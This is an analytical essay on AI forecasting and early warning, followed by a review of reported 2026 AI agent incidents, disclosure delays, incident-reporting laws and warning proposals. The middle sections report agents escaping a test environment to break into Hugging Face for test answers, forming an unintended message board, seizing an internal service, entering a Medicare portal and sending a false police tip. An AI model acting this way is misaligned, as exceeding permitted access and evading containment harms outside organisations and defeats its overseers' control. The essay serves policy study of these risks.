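*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. The study, published in April 2025 by the American Special Competitive Studies Project and a centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, was based on past research and interviews with officials, academics and companies.

The existing systems gave less notice when their forecasts were more specific. Some models scored a country's instability years ahead, others predicted the result of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead, and others predicted where something would happen only days or weeks ahead. The long-range scores could be accurate but not useful, since policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

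Balakrishnan and colleagues blame two problems. The first is that wars and coups are rare and nobody has recorded their causes in a consistent form, so models have little data to learn from. The second is that these events often depend on one person's decision. The Arab Spring began after a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire, and no analyst would have been watching him. Better models may help with the first problem, but probably much less with the second.

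The study recommends using AI to track known signs of conflict and to work out what might happen immediately after a shock. Neither use requires AI to predict the shock. It also mentions reported successes, including a commercial system that is said to have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Without a count of that system's false alarms, it is hard to know how impressive the prediction was.

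Ten months later, the research organisation Forethought was more optimistic. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes current AI systems as comparable to strong human forecasters and proposes a tool that would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn this into several questions with definite answers, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and give a probability for each question. It would then explain how those questions might differ from what the user had in mind.

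The two documents contradict each other less than they seem to. Even good human forecasters fail to predict crises reliably, so an AI system can match them and still be unreliable. AI models have also improved since both documents appeared, so they have probably gained on human forecasters.

Forecasting suits AI training because questions eventually have answers, and a system can learn from its score. But Forethought warns that language models are inconsistently calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely may not happen 70% of the time. They often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they have seen, which is a serious weakness in a search for catastrophes, where the past is least helpful. Forethought also worries that people will trust such tools too much, and recommends publishing where they do well and where they do badly.

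Sentinel could test this on its own questions. Each week, its forecasters and an AI system would answer before seeing each other's numbers, and the newsletter would print both sets. If the better side's Brier score were lower by 0.02 on average, and the gap typically varied by about 0.2 from question to question, the team would need around 400 independent questions to be fairly sure which side was better. At ten questions a week, that would take about 40 weeks, plus the time for the last questions to resolve.

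If AI did as well as people, Sentinel could ask many more questions for the same money. Its forecasters already intend to spend less time reading X and more time deciding what the software should look for. Sentinel still has reason to keep some people who find news in their own way, because if language models both select the news and estimate the probabilities, nothing in the process will catch an event the models don't recognise as important.

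### What a weekly survey of the news can miss

The news contains only what somebody has made public. In the Claude Code case, Sentinel's roundup came out about nine weeks after Anthropic detected the hackers. Publishing daily would have saved Sentinel at most four days, so only earlier disclosure would have helped much. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in its automated incident monitor, is dated November 13, the day of the announcement. SC Media, which covers the security industry, suggests that Anthropic may have had legitimate reasons for its delay.

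Reading public material is still worthwhile because important people often miss it. DeepSeek's papers and models were public for months before R1 surprised American policymakers. A short weekly summary might have reached some of them, if its forecasters had recognised the papers' importance.

Wars and elections can also crowd out coverage of slower changes in technology. Of the ten estimates in Sentinel's summary of April 20, six were about politics or war, three were about cyberattacks, and one was about shipping. This is partly a result of publishing weekly. If AI's hacking time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year but only about 3.4% in a week, which is unlikely to be that week's biggest news.

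Sentinel does ask some questions about these trends. In February 2026, it gave a 12% chance that a Chinese model would enter the top three on Epoch AI's capabilities index by the end of the year. Sur and Sempere think tracking long-term trends is mainly the job of groups such as Epoch AI and METR, while Sentinel watches for specific threats. That division is sensible, but someone who reads only the newsletter could underestimate how fast AI is changing. Slow changes would be easier to see if Sentinel repeated the same few questions about AI every quarter.

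Readers may also grow tired of alerts. Global catastrophes are so rare that almost any alert about one will be a false alarm, and people who see a yellow alert for weeks without consequence may stop noticing it. Sentinel's readership grew sevenfold in the year to November 2025, but this doesn't show that readers would act on a warning.

The colours would be more useful if each stood for a stated probability and a suggested response. Yellow might mean at least a 1% chance of a global catastrophe within three months, and the suggested response might be only to check emergency plans. Sentinel's proposed alert system would also let people sign up for crisis warnings by text message or telephone, so they could ignore the weekly newsletter and still hear about an emergency.

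## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the official response to warnings

Some AI incidents have taken even longer than the Claude Code espionage campaign to become public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside organisations without permission. The companies and the affected organisations have since published enough detail to show how long each case stayed hidden and why.

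### Three incidents and their dates

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They took some private data and several credentials. OpenAI (2026) called the case "an unprecedented cyber incident".

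In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

The third case was much smaller. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip went to spam. Anthropic described this kind of behaviour on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

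| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 9–13 | June 19 | July |
| AI company detects it | July 19, and links it to Hugging Face on July 20 | By August 12 | About two months later |
| Notice to those affected | July 20 | September 10 | About two months after the event |
| Publication | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 by the Australian government | October 9 by Anthropic |
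| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Apparently Anthropic |

Some of these dates differ between sources. Hugging Face says the hacking began on July 9, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), while OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems began on July 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to June 18, but it happened before dawn on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in America.

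The Hugging Face case became public within days because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. It builds AI tools and uses them to search its own security logs, so it was unusually well placed to catch an AI intruder. The Institute for Security and Technology, which rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale, makes the same point and asks who else the agents affected. Neither Services Australia, the agency behind the Medicare portal, nor the Philadelphia police seems to have known that an AI agent had been there until the company told them. The Loss of Control Observatory would also have missed both cases, because there was no user watching who could have posted a screenshot.

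### The alerts before the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported publicly on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data.

OpenAI staff investigated a July 19 alert about the company's own network and on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that the two companies had been separately investigating the same incident and that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its intruder.

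OpenAI had also received earlier signals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give these dates:

- **May 12:** an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, which grew into a message board that OpenAI had not intended.
- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
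- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** after an outage, another alert led responders to find that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 8:** agents reached the internet again.

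The June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's main systems, so OpenAI already had the evidence. The responders understood what the agents were doing, though not how dangerous it was. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

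The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many similar alerts may have come to nothing. But by the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of a break-in would justify pausing one test, because a pause disrupts so little. The July outage interrupted the hacking tests for about two days, and OpenAI coped. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, blocking the test on July 20 and stopping all work with the main model by July 25.

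OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had not applied that monitoring to this test, which involved the most capable agents.

### Where 97 days went

The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. These records make it possible to divide the delay into stages.

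| Step | Date it ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | By August 12 | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | At least 29 |
| Services Australia reads the email | September 11 | 1 |
| Its staff confirm the flaw | September 15 | 4 |
| The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | September 19 | 4 |
| The government tells the public | September 24 | 5 |

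OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which was possible only because it had kept the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain such information for investigators, and the Medicare case supports this recommendation.

OpenAI's notice was easy to miss. The company sent it at 2.42 am to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until the daily check. A company that breaks into a government system should probably notify the agency by phone. But the Australian delays were short compared with OpenAI's, and the public would still have waited 83 days if every Australian official had acted instantly.

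Some of the delay in the last two weeks was useful, because announcing the flaw before repairing it would have invited other attackers. The four weeks between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email served no such purpose. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late notice.

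News that arrives late also describes agents less capable than the latest ones. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks agents can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held through the summer, the best agents could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long by the time Australians learned of the breach.

Other cases became public only through journalists. OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is true, but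 a company can tell a website's owner what its agents did there without such a standard.

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the newest cases "critical" and discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

The known cases probably understate the usual delay between an incident and its detection. If companies found half of all incidents after one month and the other half after seven, someone looking six months into the year would see only those found after one month and conclude that detection takes a month. Company logs may still contain undiscovered incidents from the summer of 2026.

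### What the law requires

The European Union and California both set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

| Legal text | Deadline | Clock starts when | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware | National authority |
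| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay" | Not stated | EU AI Office |
| EU code of practice for those models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, otherwise 2 to 15 | The provider becomes aware | EU AI Office |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

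OpenAI would have met all of these deadlines in the Hugging Face case, since it published its role a day after discovering it. In the Medicare case, notice came at least 29 days after discovery, later than any of the fixed deadlines would allow.

But these laws probably did not cover most of what happened. California's law applies to "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A третий type is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion fits this third type. The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't qualify, and the Philadelphia tip clearly doesn't.

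The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious damage to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. It also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The code of practice comes closest to covering the summer's incidents because it lists cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary.

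A bill before the US Congress has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members introduced on July 23, cites the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a structured test, as a reason for acting. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of a short list of severe events, and only when they occur outside "structured testing".

Even if the definitions were wider, these laws would help little because their deadlines start only once a company discovers an incident. A strict 15-day rule would have moved OpenAI's email to Services Australia from September 10 to August 27 at the latest, a gain of 14 days out of 97. Finding the breach took much longer, and none of the deadlines covers that period. They could even give companies a reason to look less often, since a company cannot be late in reporting something it has not discovered. A better rule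 would also set a deadline for developers to review the logs of every agent with possible internet access. With a seven-day deadline, OpenAI should have found the Medicare breach by June 26.

These rules also require developers to report to regulators, but not to warn the victim. A regulator in Sacramento or Brussels could have read about the incident involving Services Australia's portal while the agency itself didn't know about it.

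### Who would supply, judge and act

In the first official responses to the summer's incidents, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour, though METR said its review would cover specific questions and not the root causes. Between August and November, current and former officials proposed broader plans.

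| Proposal | Who supplies information | Who judges it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jen Easterly's AI risks council (August) | AI companies and intelligence agencies | The council | One senior White House official |
| Abigail Bradshaw's early warning system (September) | AI companies, working with security agencies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Britain's near-miss reporting (October) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; two agencies are planning the response to incidents |
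| Paris Call (November) | The governments and companies that signed | Not specified | Nobody by a fixed date |

Easterly ran America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she proposes weekly meetings between technical leaders from the AI companies and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses, newly discovered abilities and foreign developments, then ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals could be and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk.

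This is the only one of the four plans that names a person who must decide. The White House official could order more testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. The plan would need no new law, so it could be set up quickly, but the companies would be free to stay out or disclose little.

Asking for the most dangerous plausible story should help with what Wohlstetter's book called a poverty of expectations, because it makes people imagine things they have not seen. It will also produce an alarming story every week. Easterly supports her case with September 11, the Challenger disaster, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima, all of which followed warnings, but she leaves out the warnings that came to nothing, as most post-mortems do. The council could track its false alarms by attaching a probability and a date to each scenario and publishing its scores inside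 government, as Sentinel does in public.

A bigger difficulty is that the council would hear from company leaders. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders did not know what their responders had found on June 27, so they could not have reported it at a weekly meeting in Washington. The council would do better if security staff could send it near-miss reports directly, with legal protection for those whose employers disapprove.

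Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, told a summit in Canberra on September 14 that Australia has an early warning system for cyber threats but not yet a formal one for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). On the same day, staff at Services Australia were starting to check OpenAI's email. Bradshaw proposed an AI warning system but did not say who would run it. It would need at least a single address that someone watches day and night. That alone would be an improvement, because the news in OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

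Britain's plans, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), are at an earlier stage. The government will look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and may use a cybersecurity bill that protects essential services such as hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident, because such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

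A reporting duty that falls only on hospitals and utilities would catch cases like Hugging Face, where the victim noticed, but miss cases like Medicare, where only the developer could have known. Near misses are even harder for victims to report, because a failed attempt often leaves no trace they can see. The duty therefore has to cover developers, who hold the logs. Near-miss reports would be useful because serious harm is too rare to provide enough cases to learn from.

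The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the widest reach but the weakest terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the agreement promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. An alert system can still be useful without every major developer, since an alert about one company's agents may lead others to check their own. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, though it could learn of that disclosure without an alert system because the news was public.

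### Would better warning help?

All these plans assume that officials will act on a good warning. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, gave reasons to doubt this in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980). He studied sudden military attacks and found that the victims had usually received warnings. The attacks succeeded because leaders did not believe the warnings, waited for better evidence, or feared that mobilising would provoke a war.

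False alarms made this worse. In May 1973 Israel mobilised troops at considerable expense against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When the signs returned that autumn, its leaders hesitated and ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of October 6, the day Egypt and Syria attacked. On this view, collecting more intelligence does little good because the failure is in the response, so countries should build defences that can survive a surprise.

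Langan Riekhof and Lin list similar reasons why policymakers can still be surprised after a warning. The warning may have come too early, seemed improbable, or arrived when they were busy with something urgent. Some leaders ignore experts whose warnings do not fit their plans.

The June 27 alert at OpenAI fits Betts's account well, since the people on call had a warning and judged that they need not act. But Betts looked mainly at attacks that succeeded, so he may have missed warnings that prevented one. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba before all of them were ready, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later. Warnings can lead to action, at least when photographs show the danger and leaders already fear it, but warnings about AI rarely meet either condition.

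Researchers supported by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reach a conclusion close to Betts's by different reasoning. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* summarises their guide. Because so many AI risks are uncertain, they want governments to concentrate less on prediction and more on reducing the weak points through which any accident or attack could do harm, keeping harm from spreading, and staying able to change course.

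The Medicare portal had a flaw that an agent could use. Repairing it beforehand would have stopped both that agent and any human criminal who found it, without anyone having to predict which would come first. During Hugging Face's investigation, the commercial AI models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from a hacker, so the company had to switch to an open model on its own computers. It now advises others to have such a model ready in advance.

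The objection is that there are too many weak points to fix, and preparation needs something to direct it. Hugging Face could give its advice only because an incident had shown what was missing. Suppose a harm could arrive by any of ten equally likely routes, and a government can block only two. Suppose also that a warning system narrows the ten to five, and that these include the real route three times out of four.

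| Policy | Chance of blocking the real route |
|---|---|
| Block two routes at random | 20% |
| Block two of the five that the warning picks out | 30% |
| The same, but leaders heed the warning one time in five | 22% |

Even a vague and unreliable warning makes the same spending 50% more effective, but almost all of that gain disappears if leaders usually ignore the warning. Betts would expect something like the last row. The Mila researchers' advice is strongest when one measure can halve the risk from all ten routes, as good backups might. Such a measure would beat every policy in the table and need no warning.

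The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to a July 2026 letter from over 1,300 employees of AI companies, who wanted governments to be able to control the pace at which AI automates its own development. IFP accepts that the danger is uncertain and recommends starting with measures that would be worth having even if it never came, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. It also wants mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models. Under its plan, officials would set thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety work or useful applications of existing AI.

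Deciding in advance is only a partial answer to Betts, since the same leaders can abandon the threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

The two sides emphasize different things but agree on a good deal. Neither expects anyone to predict when or how a serious AI incident will happen, and both would begin with precautions that are useful in any case. Both approaches also depend on incident reports. The Mila researchers want governments to adapt as they learn, but governments cannot learn from breaches that stay in company logs for months. Langan Riekhof and Lin call for work on both warning and resilience. The two sides still disagree about precautions that would be a very expensive mistake if the danger turned out to be small, such as halting the training of a major model. Backups and software updates cannot replace such measures, and a government would want a strong warning before ordering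 one.
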